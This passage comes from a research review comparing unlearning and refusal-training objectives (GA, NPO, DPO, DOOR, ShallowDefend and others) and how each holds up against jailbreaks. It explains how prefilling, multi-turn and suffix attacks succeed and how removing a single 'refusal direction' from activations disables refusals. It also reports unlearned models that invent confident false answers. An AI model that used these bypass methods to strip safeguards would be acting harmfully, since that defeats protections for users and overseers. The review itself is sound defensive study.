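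The most likely alternative to a full answer may also be the same fact in other words. If training suppresses "Angelina Miller's year of birth is 1989", then "She was born in 1989" may well gain probability. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that under GA, probability first moved to likely rephrasings and later collapsed, while under NPO it stayed with likely paraphrases. NPO, the gentler method, can therefore preserve more of the information it was meant to remove.

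Liao and colleagues found something similar across languages. An NPO model answered a biology question with repeated symbols when they asked in English, but gave the information when they asked in Spanish, so it had not lost the knowledge.

### Fabricated answers and honesty

Whether a wrong answer counts as a failure depends on the standard used. Unlearning is usually defined as making a model behave as if it had been retrained without the forgotten data. A model retrained without Angelina Miller's record might well invent a year of birth, so an unlearned model can also invent one and meet this definition. Zhang and colleagues accept fluent wrong answers for this reason. They criticize "I don't know" training because their rejection-tuned and DPO models also gave that reply to commonsense questions.

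In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter standard, under which an unlearned model should admit that it doesn't know and still say so when asked again. They tested nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and none met the standard.

One question was about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A model unlearned with NPO replied with repeated tokens. A model unlearned with RMU, which pushes the internal activations for unwanted text in a random direction, invented a description of the drug. The invented description is probably more dangerous to a user because nothing marks it as wrong.

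Some NPO models also appeared to admit ignorance when they were choosing an answer regardless of its content. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with GA-based methods chose it very often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers changed its text to "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, both near the 20% expected from guessing.

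The researchers trace this behavior to the first token. After GA or NPO, the models put almost all of the probability for that position on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. The squeezing effect predicts this kind of concentration because it pushes the probability of one alternative toward 1, as it did with "Lyon".

Training the model to refuse after RMU had removed its ability to answer helped only partly. The researchers asked each question once, then followed up on those the model refused.

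| Model | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa, the researchers' own method, extracts the internal state associated with refusing from 20 prompts that the RMU model refused, then trains the model to enter a similar state on forgotten topics. It does not train the model on refusal text. The first-time refusal rates in the last two rows are close, but with ReVa the model was much more likely to refuse the second time as well. When ReVa followed another unlearning method, BLUR, the model refused 64.3% of the questions the first time and 63.0% both times.

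Training on refusals without RMU also produced a fairly high refusal rate, but the model kept its high accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so its "I don't know" was false. The ReVa models gave more truthful refusals in conversation, but when "I don't know" was an option in a multiple-choice question, they chose it less than 10% of the time.

### Separating forgetting from refusing

If refusal text is poor at removing knowledge and negative training is poor at producing sensible replies, a developer can use a different mechanism for each task. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distinguishable Deletion* by leaving the refusal out of training. They train the model to enter a recognizable state when asked about material it should forget, and a separate check then replaces its reply.

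The check uses a quantity called free energy,

E = −T log Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

where z_v is the logit of token v and T is a temperature. Large logits give low energy, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model has an answer ready. Training penalizes low energy on the forget set and high energy on the retain set. The limits come from the original model's own logits, using the less likely half of the vocabulary for the forget set and the more likely half for the retain set. When someone uses the model, the system averages the highest energies in a reply. If the average exceeds a threshold, it replaces the reply with a randomly chosen refusal.

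These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after forgetting 10% of TOFU. All methods used a retain loss, and higher scores are better. Another language model judged the quality of the replies to forget questions.

| Method | Erasing | Retention | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| GA | 6.99 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
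| Distinguishable Deletion | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

Comparing NPO with DPO gives a good idea of what a refusal target contributes. The two scored similarly on erasing and retention, but DPO, which trained the model on a target reply, produced far better replies. Distinguishable Deletion's replies were better still, which is less surprising because its refusals are ready-made.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Subtracting 10 from every logit raises the energy by 10 but leaves every probability the same, so a model could satisfy the energy loss and still rank "Paris" first. The WMDP results suggest that training did more than this. Distinguishable Deletion lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.6% to 25.7%, which a uniform shift in the logits could not have done. NPO lowered it almost as far, to 26.5%, but did slightly more damage to general knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell from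 58.5% to 50.1% with NPO and to 52.6% with Distinguishable Deletion.

The refusal is not part of the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the energy check gets its raw reply. Safety then depends entirely on how much the training erased.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* trains the model itself both to forget and to refuse. Its knowledge component applies an NPO loss only to the words that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the loss lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood" and is not applied to the other words, which avoids the damage GA does to ordinary words.

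The response component uses text the model writes during training. A frozen copy, instructed to treat the information as unavailable, scores each token, and the trained model learns to match the copy's probabilities. The copy can still produce the answer and tends to complete the name if the model has begun to write it. The method therefore removes the name from the copy's probabilities before the model learns from them. A third component preserves answers to retained questions, and without it the model refused all of them.

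With Qwen3-VL-8B and a forget set of 5%, accuracy on forgotten multiple-choice questions fell from 61.7% to 5.0%, compared with 54.2% after NPO. Ratings of how well the model acknowledged its ignorance averaged 4.42, compared with 0.14 for NPO. Accuracy on retained questions rose slightly, from 59.8% to 62.3%. But on the benchmark's separate test set, accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%. Much of the forgetting apparently did not carry over to questions outside the training data.

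The 5.0% is also far below chance, as was the 15.8% that the full method scored when the model could not refuse. If a model systematically avoids the correct answer, someone can recover it by looking for the least likely option. "Paris", for example, would be the least likely token after eleven steps of GA. The researchers therefore checked where the model ranked the correct option. It came last in 24.2% of cases, almost exactly the chance rate, so picking the lowest-ranked option would not recover the answers.

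The two components do not seem to work independently, despite the paper's title. Removing the knowledge component had raised that 15.8% to 50%, but removing the response component raised it to 58.3%. The NPO loss on the name thus removed very little by itself, and most of the forgetting appeared only when the model also learned what to say instead. This may be because the NPO loss trains the model only on what follows the exact words of the old answer, while the response component also covers the openings that the model writes on its own.

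## How each objective holds up against jailbreaks

Refusal training usually covers a narrow range of contexts, in which a refusal directly follows a harmful request. A jailbreak puts the model in a context that the training left out. The choice between SFT, DPO and NPO affects how often jailbreaks succeed, but in the experiments so far it has mattered less than how far into a response the model was trained to refuse and whether it was trained to refuse in long conversations.

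### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, compared chat models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer from another model, and computed

D_t = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<t))

at every position t of the answer. D_t is large when the two models would continue the same partial answer differently. In the Llama-2 and Gemma models of the time, it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same words as a model without safety training.

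The researchers called this shallow safety alignment. Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of beginning a harmful answer and a 0.8 probability of completing it once begun. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.4. Training that only lowers the probability of beginning to 0.001 reduces this to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attack makes the model begin the answer, the probability that it completes it is still 0.8.

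Whether the chat models refused depended heavily on how their replies began. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot". Prefilling attacks, which supply the start of a harmful answer, had the opposite effect on the chat model, succeeding 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40.

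Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the same model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% with a loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and constrained later ones weakly, so protecting the opening preserved most of the refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that brief fine-tuning on harmless data involving refusal openings also weakens safety.

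KL divergence has no sign, so a large value could mean that a model has become safer or less safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead uses a signed measure, the drop in the log-probability of each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 in its baseline models and 9.0 in models trained with a staged curriculum. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a drop of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Even the baseline training therefore had some effect well past the opening of the answer.

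### Why training concentrates on the opening

Part of the explanation lies in the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals don't start a harmful answer and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores the model's own replies. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for what it would write there.

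Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue in line with what it has already written, which they call autoregressive consistency. In the idealized form, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε.

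With SFT, nearly all the learning happens at the opening of the refusal, because the gradient at each token, 2(1 − q_k), is close to zero where the model is already confident. The gradient is also close to zero for the later words of a fixed refusal string, but here the base model is confident before training begins. Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern persists over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps, for both SFT and DPO.

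DPO still has this problem, even though its dispreferred response is a harmful answer that includes the later positions. As with gradient ascent, the gradient is small while the model is confident of the unwanted token. DPO also weights the gradient by a factor that depends on the probability of the whole answer. Making the first token very unlikely is enough to shrink this weight, and training then does almost nothing more to make the later tokens less likely.

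Real models are less consistent than the theorem assumes. When Lyu and colleagues measured two base models on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5. At that level, the SFT gradient is 1, half its maximum, so later refusal tokens still produce sizable updates. But those updates teach the model how to word the rest of a refusal and don't directly teach it what to do after a harmful opening.

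Changing where refusals appeared in the training data made a large difference under the same loss. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals placed directly after harmful requests, and a prefilling attack with 25 tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time. When they placed the refusals after the beginnings of harmful answers, the rate was 3.8%. It rose to 20.9% when the attack supplied 100 tokens, twice the length used in training.

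### Why DPO stops raising the refusal

DPO has another weakness that would remain even with one-token responses. The weight on its updates shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, whether or not the refusal itself has become likely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO therefore stops raising the refusal's probability soon after the ratio of that probability to the harmful answer's exceeds its starting value.

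Suppose a model has three possible replies to a harmful request, and the second harmful answer appears nowhere in the training data. DPO raises the refusal's logit by 3 and lowers the first answer's by 3:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in the training data | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Another harmful answer | 0.0999 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

With b = 0.5, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the model would refuse only 1.4% of the time. Its most likely reply is the harmful answer that did not appear in training. SFT on the refusal would still have a gradient of 1.97 at this point, and it would push both harmful answers down in proportion to their probabilities.

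DPO can also make the refusal less likely than it was. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

If the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses overlap enough, both responses become less likely, and the preferred one improves only relative to the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. *Suan* (2026) describes the fall in the preferred response's probability as a systematic problem for DPO and related methods.

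*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites earlier work by Razin and colleagues, who found that a fall in the preferred response's probability during training can be harmless but becomes catastrophic when probability shifts to responses with the opposite meaning. The fall was largely absent in the paper's own experiments, which added an SFT term on the preferred response, but the paper did not test whether it would have appeared without that term.

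The refusal text may also contribute to the problem. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), many DPO datasets use unnatural refusals as preferred responses, so training reinforces behavior the model rarely shows on its own and encourages shortcuts. The paper instead proposes sampling several responses and preferring one that is safe, natural and helpful.

### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao and colleagues addressed DPO's weakness with Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which trains the refusal and suppresses the harmful answer in separate terms:

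L_DOOR = −log p(r | x, h_<k) + L_NPO

Here r is the refusal, h is a harmful answer, and h_<k is a prefix of h with random length. The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows this prefix. Unlike DPO's updates, its updates do not shrink when the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The second term is the NPO loss on the harmful answer. Ordinary SFT on harmless requests serves as a retain loss.

DOOR's SFT term lowers the probability of replies that appear in neither term, while its NPO term raises it by suppressing the harmful answer. At a single token, these effects cancel at the start of training, when NPO's weight is 1. As that weight shrinks, the SFT effect becomes the stronger one, so DOOR also lowers the probability of harmful answers like the second one in the table.

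A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives some refusal tokens more influence than others. The weight of token r_t is

(p*(r_t) / p_ref(r_t))^(1/τ)

where p* comes from a DPO-trained model, p_ref comes from the reference model, and τ is 5 in the main experiments. If the DPO model makes "cannot" 32 times as likely as the reference model does, the word gets a weight of 2. A token whose probability is unchanged gets a weight of 1. This concentrates training on the words that turn an answer into a refusal.

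The W-DOOR loss also applies NPO to each token of the harmful answer separately, so suppressing the opening no longer weakens the training signal on later tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute W-DOOR's stronger suppression of later harmful text to the weights on refusal tokens, but per-token NPO could be partly responsible.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a smaller Gemma model were trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. The original models wrote the refusals, so the wording was already typical of their output. The table shows attack success rates for Llama, with false refusals in the last column. The SFT row includes refusals after partly harmful answers.

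| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | Multi-turn | Optimized suffixes | Generated prompts | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.409 |
| SFT with augmentation | 0.071 | 0.511 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.396 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.521 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.456 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.489 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.447 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.440 |

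Against prefilling attacks, SFT on refusals at later positions lowered the attack success rate from 0.547 to 0.071, and adding NPO lowered it only slightly further, to 0.055. Training on later refusals helped under every objective compared, though it helped DPO less. So where the model learned to refuse mattered more than whether training also suppressed the harmful answer. Adding NPO helped more against optimized suffixes, lowering the rate from 0.143 to 0.093.

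The changes in token probabilities fit this ranking. SFT with later refusals shifted the model's predictions fairly evenly across positions, while DPO and NPO mainly shifted predictions for the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model, which is consistent with the analysis of overlapping gradients. Gradient ascent damaged the model's general ability so much that Zhao and colleagues advise against using it for safety training.

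None of this helped much in long conversations. The multi-turn test for Llama had 94 conversations, so the fall from 0.521 to 0.447 means about seven fewer harmful replies. SFT reduced the count by only one. When the researchers built the test, the original model gave a harmful reply at the end of all 94 conversations, but the final evaluation counted only about half of its replies as harmful, so differences of a few conversations are hard to interpret.

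In Gemma, the prefilling results had the same order, from 0.346 for the original model to 0.010 for SFT and 0.005 for W-DOOR. The order changed in the multi-turn results, where DPO (0.446) did better than SFT (0.505) and DOOR (0.525). W-DOOR still did best, at 0.347.

Llama resisted multi-turn attacks best with Representation Rerouting, a published defense that changes the model's internal activations on harmful content. Those attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 33.8% of the time. The defense's developers used different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

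### Refusing partway through an answer

A model can also learn to refuse at every position of a harmful answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, did this with two loss terms. One trains a full refusal after a random length of a harmful answer, much like the first term of DOOR. The other makes "sorry" the target at every token of the answer:

−Σ_t log p("sorry" | x, h_<t)

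A harmful answer of 200 tokens gives the model 200 positions at which to learn to switch to a refusal, instead of one. JensUn++ later used a similar idea for unlearning.

The researchers trained the base model Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful requests and tested it with six attacks. White-box attacks require more access to the model than black-box attacks, which only require the ability to send prompts.

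| Refusals in training | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 66.1% | 85.3% |
| Also after a random harmful opening | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| Also "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both additions | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training on refusals that follow one random opening helped a lot against the white-box attacks but little against the black-box ones, some of which disguise the request. Training with the "sorry" target helped against both. The harmful answers alone can't explain the gain, because DPO used the same answers and its average attack success rate was still 60.9%, compared with 8.8% for the full method.

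Training with the every-position target changed where refusals appeared, as intended. In the ordinary model, more than 80% of safe replies had "sorry" at the start. With the every-position target, 22.3% had it after the 30th token, so the user may see some harmful text first. On one attack, the new model defended against 79 of the 82 requests that had succeeded against the ordinary model, but in 41 of those 79 cases it began a harmful answer before stopping.

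The average score on three helpfulness tests barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4, but none of the three focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim's results give some reason for concern about such requests, because a shared opening caused false refusals in their experiments, and a single repeated word is an extreme form of shared opening.

Training on harmful openings doesn't fully protect the rest of a response. Lyu and colleagues tested attacks that redirect a reply after it has begun as a refusal. Using a short piece of harmful text, these attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time against the model trained on harmful openings, compared with 3.8% for prefilling attacks of the same length.

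They then trained a model to recover from harmful text at later points, choosing the cases where it most strongly favored continuing it. The success rate of these later attacks fell to 2.7%, while that of prefilling attacks rose slightly to 6.5%. Refusals seem most reliable in the kinds of context that training covered.

### Checking the answer as it grows

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety check during generation without changing the model's weights. Each of a chat model's turns opens with a marker, which refusal training has repeatedly paired with a decision about whether to refuse. The method inserts this marker at regular intervals in an unfinished reply. One version lets the model continue briefly and stops the reply if that continuation is a refusal. The other applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activations at the marker.

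They tested Gemma-2-9B with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place:

| Gemma-2-9B | Refusals on AdvBench | Refusals on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned on refusals after harmful openings | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Check by brief continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Check by classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The Gemma model was fine-tuned using Qi and colleagues' approach. In their own tests, fine-tuning with 256 examples had reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate under prefilling from 57.0% to 4.5% at 40 tokens. The fine-tuned Gemma model still failed about half the time at 500 tokens, so the training had moved the point of failure further into the answer. The training also gave no protection against one class of automatically written prompts, which succeeded 94% of the time against the fine-tuned model and 92% against the original.

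The deeper refusals were also fragile. After 50 steps of instruction training on harmless data, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. The classifier still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps, so activations at the marker still differed between harmful and harmless answers even when the model no longer refused.

As with Distinguishable Deletion, the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the check. A few harmful tokens may also appear before the check stops a reply. The classifier version needs access to internal activations, which some hosted services don't provide.

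### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening's influence on the rest of the reply to defend against jailbreaks. The model begins each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then answers. The decision resembles the refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues, except that the model writes its assessment first.

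The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the final decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, and whether a reply follows that decision, so the wording of the refusal doesn't affect it. They also trained SFT and DPO models on the same conversations and tested all the models on five sets of multi-turn attacks. "Safe" in the table is the average share of safe replies, and "false" is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

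| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: false | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| Explicit decision, by instruction only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Explicit decision, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

SFT improved Llama's resistance to multi-turn attacks far more here than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This fits their suspicion that their models resisted such attacks poorly because the refusal training contained no long conversations. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

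SFT was safer than DPO in Llama, but DPO was safer in Qwen, where it also caused more false refusals. The table therefore also gives no general ranking of the two. The researchers had to adjust each baseline's settings for Qwen, which may have affected the order.

Training on an explicit decision worked better than either of the other objectives, but it roughly doubled false refusals in Llama and more than tripled them in Qwen compared with before training. Attacks written by people remained hard to resist. On that test set, Llama replied safely 58.5% of the time and Qwen 75.2%.

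Most of the safety gain seems to come from the written decision. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision but kept the assessment, Llama became less safe on every test set and did worse than the untrained model against human attackers. Removing the assessment instead did much less harm to safety but increased false refusals. Overwriting the decision made some safe replies unsafe and some unsafe replies safe.

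Training changed the token probabilities mainly during the assessment and around the decision, with the changes fading over the reply. The alignment is still concentrated in the early tokens, but the model now uses them to assess the request before it starts an answer. The attacks were fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues do not establish how well the defense would work against attackers who adapt to it.

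### What a jailbreak shows about knowledge

A successful jailbreak shows that the model still had the capability after safety fine-tuning. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so anything the model adds to what is in the prompt must come from the weights. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes this argument about safety training in general, and describes such training as lowering the probability of harmful output without eliminating the model's ability to produce it.

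The capability may not include specific knowledge, though. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments checked whether a reply broke a safety policy that covered insults and hate speech as well as dangerous instructions. A model can write an insult without any hidden facts, and dangerous-looking instructions could count as a successful attack even if they were wrong. A prefilling attack also supplies part of the answer, so only what the model adds can be evidence of what it knows.

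Hu and colleagues avoid these problems by recovering birth years from a rejection-tuned model, since each question has a single right answer that the supplied words don't contain. Their result is therefore evidence that the model retained the facts, not just that it would answer.

A failed jailbreak does not show that the harmful capability is gone. Only 3.4% of prefilling attacks succeeded against a model trained with W-DOOR, but the same model still gave harmful replies in 44.7% of the multi-turn conversations. Any-Depth Alignment stopped nearly every prefilling attack without changing any of the model's weights, so the capability was still there.

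Zhao and colleagues prepared their suffixes and generated prompts against the original model, then used the same ones on every trained version. This makes the comparison between objectives fair, but attacks prepared against W-DOOR itself might succeed more often.

The same limit applies to DOOR's NPO term, which Zhao and colleagues describe as unlearning harmful knowledge. They show that W-DOOR made the harmful answers in its training data much less likely, even at later tokens. But a model could meet that objective by avoiding those answers and still give the same information in other words, as NPO models did when they moved probability to paraphrases.

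## What refusal training changes inside the model

Researchers can measure how often a model refuses by counting successful attacks, but this doesn't show how the model arrives at a refusal. To study that, they compare a model's activations and weights before and after training, or copy parts of one model into another.

### A synthetic language with one refusal token

In 2024, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* examined small transformers trained on an artificial language, which let the researchers decide exactly what counted as unsafe. Each input combined text tokens with task tokens. The text tokens, generated by a random grammar, stood for a subject such as bicycles or bombs. The task tokens stood for a verb such as "design" and specified a fixed rule for replacing every symbol in the text. The researchers labeled certain combinations of task and text as unsafe, but neither part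 alone, because "design a bomb" is unsafe while "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless.

The models first learned the language and the tasks, then learned to answer every unsafe input with a single "null" token, which stood in for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This is probably the closest controlled case to an unfamiliar fixed refusal string, because the tasks only produce symbols of the language. But the researchers didn't try other refusals, so the experiment can't show how much the results depended on the choice of token.

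They compared SFT on the null token, DPO with the null token preferred to the real answer, and an objective they called unlearning:

L = L_null − γ L_answer

L_null and L_answer are the SFT losses on the null token and on the real answer, and γ is a weight. Minimizing L trains the model to produce the null token and applies gradient ascent to L_answer. Unlike plain gradient ascent or NPO, this version of unlearning has a refusal target, so its results don't show what happens when a model learns only what to avoid.

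### Separate clusters and a small change in the weights

For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of safe inputs to get a center μ_S, and those of unsafe inputs to get a center μ_U. For an input with activation a, they then computed

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

which is positive when the input lies closer to the safe center. After refusal training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning moved the clusters further apart than SFT did. Training also stretched the unsafe cluster along one direction, which came to account for nearly 62% of its total variance. The equivalent figure for the safe cluster was 12%.

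To find the cause, the researchers looked at the first weight matrix of the MLP blocks near the end of the network. If W is this matrix before refusal training and ΔW is the change, the trained layer computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The weight change, ΔW, was small. Its effect on the layer's output, ΔWa, was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. This effect was also nearly orthogonal to anything W could produce, so the outputs for unsafe inputs gained a component that the original layer could not produce.

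Some of this orthogonality is unsurprising. Such a matrix usually has four times as many outputs as inputs, so W can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and even a random change would lie mostly outside them. However, the researchers also fine-tuned a model to follow instructions in the usual way, and the changes from refusal training were clearly more orthogonal than those from instruction tuning.

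A vector orthogonal to Wa can't cancel any part of it, so the old result is still present before the layer's nonlinear step, with a signal from training added to it. This shows that the knowledge survived in one layer, but the model may not be able to use it, because later layers could discard the old result.

The researchers tested whether the weight change ΔW causes the refusal behavior by replacing it with αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved apart. With α above 1, the SFT model became more resistant to attacks and still performed well on safe inputs. These effects indicate that ΔW contributes to refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

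In a partial repeat of the analysis on real models, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Chat separated the two kinds more than their pretrained counterparts did. These comparisons isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning less well than the synthetic ones, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why attacks got through

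The attacks on the synthetic models imitated real jailbreaks. One combined a safe and an unsafe task in the same request, and another mixed safe and unsafe subjects in the text. A third used task tokens that were missing from the refusal training but meant the same as tokens in it, much as an attacker might translate a request into another language.

Against the DPO model, the attack success rate ranged from 31.5% for mixed tasks to 97.2% for mixed subjects. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. Stronger types of attack produced activations closer to the safe cluster. Some of this is to be expected because the researchers analyzed only successful attacks, and if ΔW causes refusals, an attack would rarely succeed without avoiding its effect.

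These results support parts of both hypotheses about refusal training. The models learned to represent unsafe inputs as a distinct category, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But that category covered the training inputs much better than other equally unsafe inputs, as one would expect from a shortcut.

The attacks also showed that the models could still perform the tasks. The setup partly explains this, because many tasks were unsafe with one subject but safe with another, and training continued to reward the safe versions. Real safety training is similar in that a chat model that refuses to design bombs still has to design other things.

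### The refusal direction

If harmful requests form their own cluster, the direction from the center of the harmless cluster to the center of the harmful one is a natural place to look for a refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that in many chat models, a single such direction largely controls whether the model refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes how researchers find and remove this direction.

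They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer, at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

ρ = μ_harm − μ_harmless

They then scale ρ to length 1, which gives ρ̂, and subtract each activation's component along it while the model runs:

h ← h − (h · ρ̂) ρ̂

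Removing the refusal direction ρ̂ from an activation h leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and ρ̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model then answers many harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and its other abilities are mostly unaffected. Researchers have since also tried removing directions to recover knowledge after unlearning.

One direction works for requests about very different subjects, which is good evidence that refusal training adds a shared signal on top of subject knowledge. This doesn't show that the signal is shallow. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small model whose training stages are public, removing the direction had the most effect when Labunets estimated it at layers 7 to 10 of 16, well before the output.

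Those public stages also show when the direction appears. The base model rarely refused, and removing the estimated direction made little difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the harmful test prompts, and removing the direction stopped some refusals. Removal had a much larger effect after DPO, although the direction had barely changed since SFT. The stages used different data as well as different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

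### How repeated openings narrow the signal

Labunets traces the single direction partly to the refusal text. Let w_v be the output vector of token v, which the model multiplies by its final activation h to get that token's logit. When training raises the probability of a refusal's first token r, the gradient with respect to h is

−w_r + Σ_v p_v w_v

where p_v is the model's current probability of token v. Moving against this gradient pushes h toward w_r and away from the average of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push toward the same vector, whatever its subject. Refusals with different openings push in different directions.

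The stable rank of a matrix measures how concentrated its rows are:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along its strongest direction. It equals 1 when all the rows lie on one line. Labunets proves that, for a matrix recording the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. But if 90% begin with "I", it is only about 1.1, however varied the rest are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform set should therefore have very little effect.

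To check the link between text and activations, Labunets calculated how single training steps would change the model. Steps toward refusals moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, and steps toward random English words moved them the opposite way. The activations of refused prompts, measured from the average harmless prompt, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, close to that of the changes from the training steps. The match was partial, because the finer structure of the training-step changes at the middle layer depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

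Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each run ended at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the activations was higher, and removing the single refusal direction prevented fewer refusals.

Labunets's experiment is one of the few that keep the questions fixed, change the refusal text and measure the result inside the model. It suggests that varied refusals depend on more than one internal direction. But it used only one model, which had one billion parameters and was already safety-trained, and runs with different refusal openings took different numbers of steps. Labunets didn't test attacks that remove several directions at once, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete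 defense.

The result also provides little evidence about whether the training removed knowledge from the model. All the runs could have left its knowledge of chemistry equally intact, with a refusal signal that was harder to remove in some runs than in others.

### Comparing SFT, reasoning and preferences

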